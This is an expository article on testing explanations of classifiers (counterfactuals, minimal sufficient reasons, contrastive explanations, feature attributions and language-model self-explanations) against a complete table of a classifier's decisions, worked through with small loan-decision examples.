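# Testing explanations of a classifier against a complete table of its decisions

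## What is an explanation of a classifier, and what would make it correct?

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into a fixed set of classes. Banks use classifiers to grant or refuse loans, and hospitals use them to flag patients at risk of a disease. Many classifiers are machine-learning models, which learn their decision rules from training data. These rules are often too complex for anyone to read, so researchers in explainable AI have built methods that explain individual decisions.

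The law sometimes requires an explanation of a decision. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right, under certain circumstances, to a clear and meaningful explanation. In the United States, a creditor who refuses a loan must send the applicant the principal reasons. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) quote the official interpretation of that rule, under which the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". So a well-written notice can still break the rule if it is wrong about the classifier.

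### A loan decided from three features

A classifier is a function that assigns exactly one decision to every input. The pieces of information in an input are its features, and a feature is discrete if it has a limited number of distinct values. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, gives the example of a pregnancy classifier whose features are three medical tests with two possible results each. The classifier computes a probability and answers "yes" if it is at least 0.90, but to explain its decisions, Darwiche treats it only as a mapping from eight inputs to two answers. Numerical features such as age can often be made discrete by dividing their values into intervals.

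The input space is the set of all combinations of feature values. Its size is the number of values for each feature multiplied together, here 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods* (Amiri, Weber and colleagues, 2020) models a loan decision using three features with four values each, which makes 64 combinations.

| Feature | Values, with their numerical codes |
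|---|---|
| Job (*j*) | none (2), under one year (3), one to three years (4), over three years (5) |
| Credit score (*c*) | under 580 (0), 580–650 (1), 650–750 (2), over 750 (3) |
| Debt payments as a share of monthly income (*d*) | under 25% (0), 25–50% (1), 50–75% (2), over 75% (3) |

For applicants with a job, the rule computes the score 8(*j* − 2)² + 3*c*³ − *d*⁴ + 4 and accepts the loan if the score is at least 32. A separate formula covers applicants without a job. Suppose a lender applies this rule directly to an applicant who has been in her job for seven months, has a credit score of 600 and spends 30% of her income on debt. Her codes are *j* = 3, *c* = 1 and *d* = 1, so her score is 8 + 3 − 1 + 4 = 14 and the lender refuses her the loan.

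### Four forms of explanation

A counterfactual explanation describes an altered input that would have received a different decision: "Had your credit score been between 650 and 750, you would have got the loan." This is true because the change raises the classifier's score to 35. One to three years in the job would also have secured the loan, with a score of 38. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed this form for automated decisions and based it on the "closest possible world", the one reached by the smallest change that brings the desired outcome.

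A counterfactual describes a classifier's decision at only one other point in the input space, but readers tend to infer more from it. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whose bank tells her that she would have got the loan with $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that a balance above $14,000 is as good as exactly $14,000. The counterfactual implies neither, so if the classifier is irregular enough, her plan could fail even though the bank's statement was correct.

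A minimal sufficient reason instead gives a set of feature values that settle the decision whatever the other values are: "A job of under a year and a credit score of 580 to 650 are enough for a refusal, whatever your debts." With those two values fixed, the score is 15 − *d*⁴ and can never reach 32. The reason is minimal because neither value is enough alone. A credit score above 750 or more than three years in the job would get this applicant the loan. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) calls such a set a "sufficient reason". *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) gives a medical example in which a classifier judges a patient susceptible to a disease. The sufficient reason is that she is 55 or over and has blood type A, so her weight makes no difference.

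A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the decision. One common method is to change a feature by a fixed rule and record how far the output moves. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) gives a formula for this method. If the rule is "improve the feature by one step", the refused applicant's attributions are 24 for job, 21 for credit score and 1 for debt. If the rule is "set the feature to its best value", they are 64, 78 and 1, and credit score ranks above job. Both sets of numbers are calculated correctly, so an attribution has no definite meaning unless its rule is stated.

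The remaining form of explanation is a language model's own account of a decision it has made. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have to be different, and the model replies that it would have predicted low risk at a blood pressure of 110. This reply is an ordinary counterfactual, but the model produced it without any search or calculation over the classifier's decisions. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without access to information about how it made that prediction.

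### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what determines the classifier's decision, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the real basis for the prediction. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case.

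Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlighted text would have nothing to do with the model's output.

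The gap between plausibility and faithfulness is probably widest for language models, which developers train to produce fluent and helpful text. Herrewijnen and colleagues call the models' self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful", and cite studies in which people found the explanations persuasive even when the prediction was wrong. Researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people to rate an explanation or by comparing it with one written by a person. Neither method uses the model's decisions on any other input.

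Definitions of faithfulness vary. Jacovi and Goldberg define it by the model's "reasoning process", and Shanklin and colleagues define it by the model's behaviour on a particular input. Two programs can compute the same function by different steps. An account of one program's steps may then be false of the other, but any statement that is true of one program's decisions is true of the other's. Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons are statements about decisions, so the behavioural definition is the one that applies to them.

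### Two meanings of ground truth

Researchers who score explanations use "ground truth" to mean the correct answer, but in two senses. It can be the rule that generated the labels, such as the real causes of loan default or a formula an experimenter wrote. It can also be the behaviour of the trained model, whatever it has learned. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues draw this distinction and choose the second sense. For them, a correct explanation identifies the features that influence the prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation.

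A typing error can make the two differ. Suppose the lender's programmer types a plus instead of a minus before the debt term. The applicant's score is now 16, and the program still refuses her. But if debt payments took more than 75% of her income, her score would be 8 + 3 + 81 + 4 = 96, and the program would grant the loan. "Had you been deeper in debt, you would have got the loan" is absurd as a lending principle but correct as an explanation of this program. The earlier, sensible-sounding explanation that a new job and a weak credit score are enough for a refusal whatever the debts is now false. An evaluator who checked these explanations against the intended formula would reject the first and accept the second.

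A trained model can differ from the rule behind its data even when nobody has made a typing error. Amiri and colleagues took their answer key from the formulas that generated the labels. They discarded ten of the 64 loan combinations as unrealistic and trained two neural networks on the other 54. Both networks reproduced all 54 decisions, so the two ground truths coincide on those inputs, but that accuracy doesn't cover the other ten. On a larger data set about travel and energy use, their network was 82% accurate, and they tested explanations only on inputs it had classified correctly.

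That precaution only partly helps, because an explanation also concerns neighbouring inputs. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) finds that, on synthetic data of this kind, importance scores taken from the label-generating function do not match the decision surface of a neural network trained on the data. Judging explanations against those scores would therefore penalise a method that described the network accurately.

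Which ground truth matters depends on who is asking. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a refused loan applicant, who needs to know about the bank's particular model, with a biologist, who uses a model only to learn which genes affect a patient's response to a drug. The paper computes two versions of Shapley values, which use game theory to divide credit among contributors, for a linear model of five-year mortality that uses four features and leaves out body mass index. The version that follows correlations in the data gives credit to body mass index, while the version that intervenes on the model's inputs gives it none. Spreading credit over correlated features can be useful to the biologist, but for the applicant it is an error, since changing a feature that the model ignores cannot change the decision.

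### Why ordinary data comes without an answer key

Real data sets contain labels but no record of what a model trained on them responds to. With thousands of words or pixels as features, nobody can try every input to find out, so evaluators have had to use substitutes for that record.

One way to test an explanation is to compare it with human annotations. People mark the words or image regions that justify the label, and the evaluator checks whether the explanation picks out the same ones. A survey page by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, classes this as a test of plausibility, because a model may rely on spurious cues or on valid ones that the annotators never considered. Jacovi and Goldberg also object that wrong predictions need explaining just as much as right ones, while annotators give reasons only for the correct label.

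The other substitute is an indirect score computed from the model's responses. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions, because the decision process is not directly observable. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations. Many of them delete part of the input and measure how the output changes. The sufficiency score keeps only the features that the explanation names and checks whether the model still makes the same prediction. The comprehensiveness score deletes those features and checks whether the prediction weakens. Infidelity, a score for attributions, measures how poorly they predict the change in output when the input changes.

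Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. A housing case in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows how such conflicts arise. A family applying for public housing in the United States has assets over the $100,000 limit and owns a home, and either fact bars it from admission. A language model explains the refusal by citing the assets. Keeping only that fact leaves the refusal in place, so the explanation passes a test of sufficiency. Removing it also leaves the refusal in place, because of the home, so the explanation fails a test of comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because the assets are sufficient for the refusal but not necessary.

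The difference matters to the family, which could bring its assets under the limit, reapply and be refused again. Arunkumar V collected explanations from 20 language models for denials with more than one reason. Of the 17,859 explanations that cited at least one true reason in full, 37% were ones where no change to the cited facts would have reversed the decision. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation should claim, and that this choice must be based on the explanation's purpose.

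Scores also often disagree in practice. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two faithfulness metrics to language models' self-explanations and got conflicting results on about half of them. Some of this disagreement is an artefact of a cut-off, because one metric produces a graded score and the researchers counted only its top quarter as faithful. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanation methods for models that read documents, avoids the cut-off by correlating the metrics' rankings. Two of its faithfulness metrics showed no correlation with any of the others.

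Deletion also creates inputs unlike those the model normally receives. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that language models may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been deleted. A low score may therefore reflect the model's reaction to incomplete text as much as any fault in the explanation.

If the features are few and discrete, a researcher can test explanations without proxies by running the classifier on every possible input and recording each decision. The complete table shows how any change to the inputs would affect the decision, so an evaluator can look up whether a proposed counterfactual changes the decision or a proposed reason guarantees it. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) does this for an access policy with 124,416 possible requests.

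## How does querying every input reveal the exact decision boundary?

Building a complete table takes one query per input, and everything else is bookkeeping. The researcher:

1. chooses the features and the values each one can take;
2. forms every combination of those values, one to a row;
3. turns each row into an input the classifier accepts;
4. queries the classifier on each input and records the decision;
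5. compares neighbouring rows and marks the pairs with different decisions.

The spacing between the listed inputs limits how precisely the table can locate a decision boundary. Mayne and colleagues, who build such tables for language models, list house sizes from 500 to 10,000 square feet in steps of 500. If a model's decision changes between 3,000 and 3,500 square feet, their table can only place the change somewhere between those two sizes, because a house of 3,200 square feet, for example, is outside the input space.

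A language model needs text rather than a row of values, so Mayne and colleagues write one template for each task and fill in the values. In the house template, they state that the data come from the United States in 2015, list the size and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors in a fixed order, and ask whether the price is above or below $1,500,000. The model must reply with only one of the two answers, so that a program can record each reply as a decision.

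Because the wording is fixed, the prompts for two neighbouring houses differ in a single number. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, any difference between the two decisions must come from that number. Mayne and colleagues therefore turn off random variation in the models' outputs wherever the model allows it. The resulting table depends on the template as well as the model, so another wording could produce a different table.

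Each query also needs a fresh conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may decide differently than it would from the input alone. A complete table already records the decisions from these separate queries, so when a model proposes a counterfactual, Mayne and colleagues look up the counterfactual's row instead of querying the model again.

### Which inputs are neighbours?

For continuous features, a decision boundary is a line or surface that separates classes. A discrete input space has no points between adjacent inputs, so its boundary is the set of pairs of neighbouring inputs that the classifier classifies differently. This set depends on how "neighbouring" is defined.

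Two inputs are neighbours if they differ in exactly one feature, by the smallest change that feature allows. For a binary feature, that is a switch to the other value. For a whole-number feature, or an ordinal feature with ordered values such as income bands, it is one step up or down. A categorical feature such as blood type has no order, so a change to any other value counts. These rules are consistent with the distances that Mayne and colleagues use for single features. For a numerical or ordinal feature, the distance is the difference divided by the feature's full range. For a categorical feature, it is 0 if the value stays the same and 1 if it changes.

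All three features of the loan rule introduced earlier are ordinal. Applicants with a job can have 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 combinations of values, which form 104 neighbouring pairs. The rule accepts 29 of the 48 combinations, and 22 of the 104 pairs cross the boundary. The refused applicant, with seven months in her job and a credit score of 600, belongs to two of those 22, because one step up in either job or credit score would get her the loan.

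If her credit score were under 580, she would need to move up two credit bands instead of one, since the rule also refuses the next band. A researcher who treated the bands as unordered categories would count that jump as a single change and mark an extra boundary pair, even though the decisions in the table would be the same.

Some neighbouring inputs are farther apart than others. Mayne and colleagues measure the distance between two inputs by averaging the distances for each feature. In their heart-disease task, changing a patient's sex counts as much as moving from the lowest blood pressure on the list to the highest, and seven times as much as one step in blood pressure. Finding the boundary requires only a list of neighbours, but the distances matter for finding the closest input with a different decision.

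### An example with eight rows

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use a classifier small enough to print in full. It has three binary features and computes

*f* = (*x*₁ and *x*₂) or (not *x*₁ and *x*₃).

For example, a lender might ask employed applicants for a payslip and everyone else for a guarantor. Here *x*₁ = 1 means the applicant is employed, *x*₂ = 1 means she has a payslip, and *x*₃ = 1 means she has a guarantor. A decision of 1 grants the loan.

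| *x*₁ (employed) | *x*₂ (payslip) | *x*₃ (guarantor) | Decision | Single changes that reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | *x*₃ |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | *x*₁, *x*₃ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | *x*₁, *x*₃ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | *x*₃ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | *x*₂ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | *x*₁, *x*₂ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | *x*₁, *x*₂ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | *x*₂ |

Every row has three neighbours, one for each feature. Eight rows with three neighbours each would make 24 pairs, but this counts every pair twice, so there are 12. Writing each row as a string of three digits, the pairs that cross the boundary are:

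- for *x*₁: 001–101 and 010–110;
- for *x*₂: 100–110 and 101–111;
- for *x*₃: 000–001 and 010–011.

Of the 12 pairs of inputs that differ in one bit, 6 cross the boundary. The payslip affects the decision only for employed applicants, and the guarantor only for unemployed applicants. An applicant who becomes employed gains the loan if they have a payslip but no guarantor (010 to 110), and loses it if they have a guarantor but no payslip (001 to 101).

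With two classes, the boundary contains almost as much information as the table. Given the six crossing pairs and the decision for one row, a reader can fill in the other seven by moving between neighbours and switching the decision at each crossing.

### Why the table is exact

A classifier is a function from inputs to decisions, so a table of its decisions for every possible input contains the whole function. A researcher can find the exact boundary by comparing rows, without estimating it. Nobody can list every input of a network with continuous features, but *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) shows how to convert some of these networks into exactly equivalent trees.

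An incomplete table leaves a surprising amount open. Suppose the input space has *N* rows and the researcher has queried *n* of them. With two classes, each remaining row could hold either decision, whatever the others hold, so

2^(*N* − *n*)

functions still fit the observations. With *k* classes, the number is *k*^(*N* − *n*). Before the first query, *m* binary features allow 2^(2^*m*) functions, which is 256 for three features and 65,536 for four.

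Amiri and colleagues left out ten of the 64 loan combinations, so 2^10 = 1,024 functions agree with their loan rule on the other 54. In the eight-row example, omitting just the decision for 111 leaves two possible functions, one with six boundary pairs and the other with seven.

Querying more rows does not, by itself, help predict the next one, because exactly half of the functions that fit the queried rows give a "yes" on any particular unqueried row. Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, in the section *7.6 Limitations*, states a more general result, the no-free-lunch theorem. For any two predictors, each beats the other on the unseen inputs for the same number of functions that fit the training data.

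Learning from samples still works in practice because some functions are much likelier than others. A learner has to choose among the functions that fit, and it usually chooses the simplest. This is often right, but it can fail even on the eight-row example. A researcher who queried only the four employed applicants would find that the decision always follows the payslip, with or without a guarantor. The simplest conclusion is that the lender looks only at payslips. That is one of 2^4 = 16 functions that fit, and it is wrong for two of the four unemployed applicants. An evaluator who relied on it would reject a correct explanation that mentioned the guarantor.

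### What assumptions would save

Each added feature multiplies the number of rows in the table. Huang and Marques-Silva consider truth tables realistic for up to 30 or 40 binary features, but 30 features already make more than a billion rows, far too many to query a language model on. An assumption about the classifier can replace some of the queries.

One natural assumption is that the classifier is monotone, meaning that improving a feature never turns a "yes" into a "no". A "yes" for one applicant then implies a "yes" for everyone who is at least as good on every feature, and a "no" implies a "no" for everyone who is no better on any feature. Only 20 of the 256 functions of three binary features are monotone.

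Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, studies this problem with a person in place of the classifier. She wants to learn which sets of criteria an option must satisfy for a decision-maker to call it good. If a set is enough, any larger set is enough too, so the answers form a monotone function. In the worst case, the number of questions needed for *n* criteria is

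C(*n*, ⌊*n*/2⌋) + C(*n*, ⌊*n*/2⌋ + 1),

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* items from *n*, and ⌊*n*/2⌋ is half of *n*, rounded down. This comes to 6 of the 8 rows for three criteria and 462 of the 1,024 rows for ten. A questioning method devised by the mathematician Georges Hansel never exceeds this number.

Monotonicity therefore saves only a quarter of the queries in the first case and just over half in the second. Some functions need far fewer queries. If a monotone classifier accepts everybody, one query about the worst possible applicant is enough to prove it. But as *Competitive learning of monotone Boolean functions* (2014) points out, Hansel's method is poor at taking advantage of such easy cases. With ten features, it would still make at least 252 queries.

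Saving queries this way can also make the table wrong. The mistyped loan program from earlier adds the debt term instead of subtracting it. Suppose an evaluator assumes that more debt can never help an applicant. She queries the program about someone with seven months in a job, a credit score of 600 and the lowest level of debt, and the program refuses the loan. She then fills in "refuse" for the three higher levels of debt without querying the program. But the program accepts the applicant at the highest level, so her table is wrong for an input where the program makes an error.

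Whenever the evaluator uses this shortcut, she skips the rows whose values the monotonicity assumption forces, so she cannot discover whether the classifier violates the assumption in those rows. The assumption is doubtful for some features. Mayne and colleagues note that income does not necessarily rise with age.

Knowing that the classifier ignores a certain binary feature would halve the table. But whether a classifier ignores a feature such as sex is often what people want an explanation to reveal.

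### Complete labels and complete decisions

Some well-known data sets already contain every combination of their feature values. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MONK's Problems* (1992) were the basis of the first international comparison of learning algorithms. The repository's *Car Evaluation* (1997) rates cars on features such as price and safety. Its rows "completely cover the attribute space", according to a copy of its original notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. The repository's *Nursery* (1997) ranks applications to nursery schools in Ljubljana, Slovenia. *Balance Scale* (Siegler, 1994) lists which way a scale tips for different weights and distances from the centre. In all four, the number of rows equals the number of values each feature can take, multiplied together across the features.

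| Data set | Number of values per feature | Rows | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONK's Problems | 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 | 432 | artificial rules, with noise added in one of three problems |
| Car Evaluation | 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 1,728 | a hierarchical decision model |
| Nursery | 3 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 | 12,960 | a hierarchical decision model |
| Balance Scale | 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 | 625 | comparison of weight × distance on each side |

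These lists are complete, but they contain labels, and a classifier trained on them may decide some rows differently.

The first of the MONK's problems shows how a network's decisions can differ from the labels. OpenML's *The Monk's Problems* (1992) gives the rule as "yes" if the first two features are equal or the fifth feature is 1, which holds for 216 of the 432 rows. A network that had learned only the second half of the rule would answer "yes" on 108 rows and wrongly answer "no" on another 108, making it 75% accurate. The complete table of its answers would show that changing the first feature never changes its decision, although it often changes the label. An explanation that mentions the first feature would therefore be false for this network, even though it is correct for the rule.

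The researcher runs the trained network on all 432 rows, without using the labels, and records its outputs. If every output matches the row's label, either the outputs or the labels can serve as the answer key, but the researcher has to query every row to find that out.

A dataset's labels can also be the complete table of an older system's decisions. The Nursery labels come from a decision model used in the 1980s, when nursery schools had too many applicants and rejected families often needed an objective explanation. The 12,960 rows record that model's decisions, so anyone could use them to check an explanation based on it. If a neural network is trained on the same rows today, the labels are the answers it was supposed to learn, which may differ from its actual decisions.

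### Overfitting and the train/test split

A model overfits if it learns accidental details of its training data and then does badly on new cases. To detect this, developers train a model on one part of the data and test it on the rest. The test estimates how often the model will be right about inputs it has not seen.

A complete table records what the model decides for every input, so nothing has to be estimated, and it doesn't matter which rows were in the training set. If a network has memorised its training rows and guesses badly on the others, the bad guesses are still its decisions and belong in the table. The table is just as exact for an overfitted network, although the network's boundary may be ragged and hard to explain briefly.

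Mayne and colleagues likewise consider the accuracy of a model's predictions irrelevant, because they use those predictions as the ground truth. For example, their prompts ask about incomes in 2018 and house prices in 2015, and a language model might misjudge the effect of inflation since then. The table would also still be a correct record of a model's car ratings if the model had been trained on the Car Evaluation file, although that training would spoil a test of how accurate the ratings are.

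A split becomes useful again if the explanation method learns from the table. Some methods fit a simple model to a classifier's decisions and use it as the explanation. That model could memorise the rows it was fitted to, so an evaluator has to hold some rows back to measure how well it predicts the classifier's other decisions.

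## Which correct explanations can be computed from a complete table?

A complete table records only decisions. To score an explanation, an evaluator also needs a reference explanation, which is the correct one under a stated definition of explanation. Researchers use several definitions. An evaluator can compute the reference explanation for each definition from the same table, but the results sometimes conflict.

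The eight-row lending example is small enough to do this by hand. The lender asks employed applicants (*x*₁ = 1) for a payslip (*x*₂ = 1) and everyone else for a guarantor (*x*₃ = 1). Ana is employed and has a guarantor but no payslip, so her row is 101 and the lender refuses her. Ben is employed and has both a payslip and a guarantor, so his row is 111 and he gets the loan.

### The closest input with a different decision

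The minimal counterfactual for an input *x* is the closest input that receives a different decision:

*x*\* = the input *x*′ with the smallest distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) among all those with *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*).

A program can find the closest input to *x* that has a different decision in one pass through the table. It skips every row with the same decision as *x*, measures the distance from *x* to each remaining row, and keeps the closest one.

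If distance is the share of features that change, Ana has two minimal counterfactuals, each at a distance of 1/3. She would get the loan with a payslip (111), and she would also get it without her job (001), because the lender would then accept her guarantor. Ben has only one, because losing his payslip (101) is the only single change that would make the lender refuse him. The table doesn't contain the information needed to break Ana's tie. The evaluator would have to supply it, for example by choosing a distance that treats losing a job as a bigger change than finding a payslip.

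Suppose an explainer tells Ben that he would have been refused with neither a job nor a guarantor. Row 010 confirms this, so the counterfactual is valid. It lies at a distance of 2/3, though, while the closest one lies at 1/3. Mayne and colleagues call the difference the excess distance:

excess distance = *d*(*x*, *x*′) − *d*(*x*, *x*\*).

Here it is 1/3. If the explainer had instead told Ben that he would have been refused the loan if he had lost his job and nothing else had changed, row 011 would show this to be false. Mayne and colleagues average the excess distance over valid counterfactuals only. An invalid counterfactual can be closer to the original input than any valid one, which would make its excess distance negative.

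Validity is cheap to test even without a table, because one fresh query shows whether the proposed input changes the decision. Minimality is much more expensive. To prove that a counterfactual is minimal, an evaluator has to check every input closer than the candidate and find that none of them changes the decision. If the candidate changes *d* of *m* binary features, the number of closer inputs is

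C(*m*, 1) + C(*m*, 2) + … + C(*m*, *d* − 1).

With ten features, proving that a candidate that changes four of them is minimal means checking 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 inputs, those that change one, two or three features. A complete table of 1,024 rows includes those 175 inputs and also has the decisions needed to check explanations for the other 1,023 inputs. Disproving minimality can be quicker, since one closer input with a different decision is enough.

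### Values that guarantee the decision

A set of features *S* is sufficient for the decision on *x* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x*′ that has the same values as *x* on all features in *S*.

A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set with no smaller sufficient set inside it. To check whether a set is sufficient, a program finds the rows that match *x* on those features and tests whether they all have the same decision. The next table shows the result for every set of features, along with the share of matching rows in which the lender grants the loan. The Shapley values below are computed from these shares.

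| Features held fixed | Ana: share granted | Sufficient for her refusal? | Ben: share granted | Sufficient for his loan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | no | 1/2 | no |
| *x*₁ | 1/2 | no | 1/2 | no |
| *x*₂ | 1/4 | no | 3/4 | no |
| *x*₃ | 3/4 | no | 3/4 | no |
| *x*₁, *x*₂ | 0 | yes | 1 | yes |
| *x*₁, *x*₃ | 1/2 | no | 1/2 | no |
| *x*₂, *x*₃ | 1/2 | no | 1 | yes |
| all three | 0 | yes | 1 | yes |

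Ana's only minimal sufficient reason is {*x*₁, *x*₂}, namely that she is employed and has no payslip. Ben has two. His job and payslip together guarantee the loan, and so do his payslip and guarantor.

An evaluator who needs just one reason can skip most of this table. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, give a deletion algorithm that needs one sufficiency check per feature:

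1. Start with all the features.
2. Take the next feature and check whether the set would still be sufficient without it.
3. If so, delete the feature. If not, keep it.
4. Stop when every feature has had its turn.

For Ben, the algorithm first tries to delete *x*₁. Rows 011 and 111 are both approvals, so *x*₂ and *x*₃ are sufficient and the algorithm deletes *x*₁. Deleting *x*₂ would leave only *x*₃, and row 101 is a refusal, so *x*₂ stays. Deleting *x*₃ would leave only *x*₂, and row 010 is a refusal, so *x*₃ stays. The result is {*x*₂, *x*₃}.

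The algorithm does not need to retry the features it kept, as Marques-Silva (2023) explains in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*. Fixing more features can never undo a guarantee, so if a set is sufficient, every set that contains it is too. If the algorithm could not delete a feature from a larger set, it therefore cannot delete it after the set has shrunk. For a reason with ten features, this means checking ten single deletions instead of 1,023 smaller sets.

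The order of deletion affects the result. If the algorithm tries deleting *x*₃ first, it returns Ben's other reason, {*x*₁, *x*₂}. Multiple reasons are common in larger tables too. In the access policy of *Procedure without Judgment*, 52% of possible requests have more than one. An evaluator who accepted only the reason the algorithm returned would mark other correct answers as wrong, so the answer key has to list every reason.

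The returned reason is also not always the smallest. In *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) explain the decisions of simple machines that read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it. One of their machines accepts "bbbbb". The first two letters are enough to explain this, but so is the third letter alone. A deletion algorithm that discards the third letter first cannot find the shorter reason.

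A program can find every reason by checking every set of features. For *m* binary features, this takes 3^*m* row lookups if the program starts over for each set, which is 27 for the lending example and 59,049 for ten features. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) notes that all the sufficient reasons can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the truth table, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rows. The main obstacle is still the size of the table.

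A minimal sufficient reason may still have to be computed even when the classifier is a readable set of rules. Marques-Silva gives a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no tests, that examines all five of its features before it classifies one input, although two of them already guarantee the result. The tree's path is a correct account of the tests it ran, but it is not a minimal sufficient reason.

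Sufficiency is all or nothing, even for explanations that nearly guarantee the decision. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) describes a graded version, which is the fraction of matching inputs that keep the decision. The lender refuses three of the four applicants without a payslip, so "You have no payslip" scores 3/4 as an explanation of Ana's refusal. "You are employed" scores 2/4, because the lender refuses two of the four employed applicants.

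A sufficient reason also guarantees only the decision. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that it does not show how confident the model is across the inputs the reason covers. If a classifier refuses one applicant with near certainty and another narrowly, a table of decisions records "refuse" for both.

### Changes that could reverse the decision

A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features whose values, if allowed to change, could reverse the decision. Formally, a set *Y* can reverse the decision if

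*f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*) for some input *x*′ that has the same values as *x* on all features outside *Y*,

and it is a contrastive explanation if no smaller set inside it can do the same. To test a set, a program holds the other features fixed and looks for a row with a different decision. The deletion algorithm works here too, with this test in place of the sufficiency check.

Ana has two contrastive explanations, {*x*₁} and {*x*₂}. Ben's are {*x*₂} and {*x*₁, *x*₃}, because he would lose the loan if he had no payslip, or if he had neither a job nor a guarantor.

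Contrastive explanations differ from minimal counterfactuals in two ways. First, they name the features to change but not the new values, which matters when a feature has more than two possible values. The refused applicant with a credit score of 600 could get her loan with a score of 650–750 or above 750. Both changes fall under the contrastive explanation {credit score}, but only the change to 650–750 is a minimal counterfactual. Second, a contrastive explanation need not be the closest change. Losing both job and guarantor is further from Ben's situation than losing a payslip, but it still counts as a contrastive explanation because neither loss alone would change the decision.

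Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations determine each other. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set, and it is minimal if no member can be dropped. The minimal sufficient reasons for a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. The result builds on Reiter's work on diagnosing faults in systems.

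Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If they shared none, the applicant could change the features in the contrastive explanation, keep every value in the reason and receive a different decision, so the reason would not guarantee the original decision.

Ben's contrastive explanations are {*x*₂} and {*x*₁, *x*₃}. A hitting set must include *x*₂ and either *x*₁ or *x*₃, so the minimal hitting sets are {*x*₁, *x*₂} and {*x*₂, *x*₃}, which are his two sufficient reasons. The same relation holds for the earlier family that was refused public housing. Its assets and its home are each a sufficient reason for the refusal, so the only contrastive explanation contains both.

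The relation also yields a way to find a smallest sufficient reason without checking every set, which Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva use. For Ben, it runs as follows:

- With nothing fixed, row 010 is a refusal. It differs from Ben's row in *x*₁ and *x*₃, so every reason must include one of them.
- Try {*x*₁}. Row 100 is a refusal and differs in *x*₂ and *x*₃, so every reason must include one of those as well.
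- Try {*x*₃}, which meets both demands. Row 101 is a refusal and differs only in *x*₂, so every reason must include *x*₂.
- Try {*x*₂, *x*₃}. All the matching rows grant the loan, so this set is sufficient, and no single feature meets all three demands.

Finding the smallest hitting set is a hard problem in general, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern solvers can do it in practice, and that doing so is often faster than searching for the smallest explanation directly.

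### Which features matter at all

A feature is relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one minimal sufficient reason. Marques-Silva also calls a feature necessary if it appears in every one. Ana's job and missing payslip are both necessary, and her guarantor is irrelevant. All three of Ben's features are relevant, but only his payslip is necessary.

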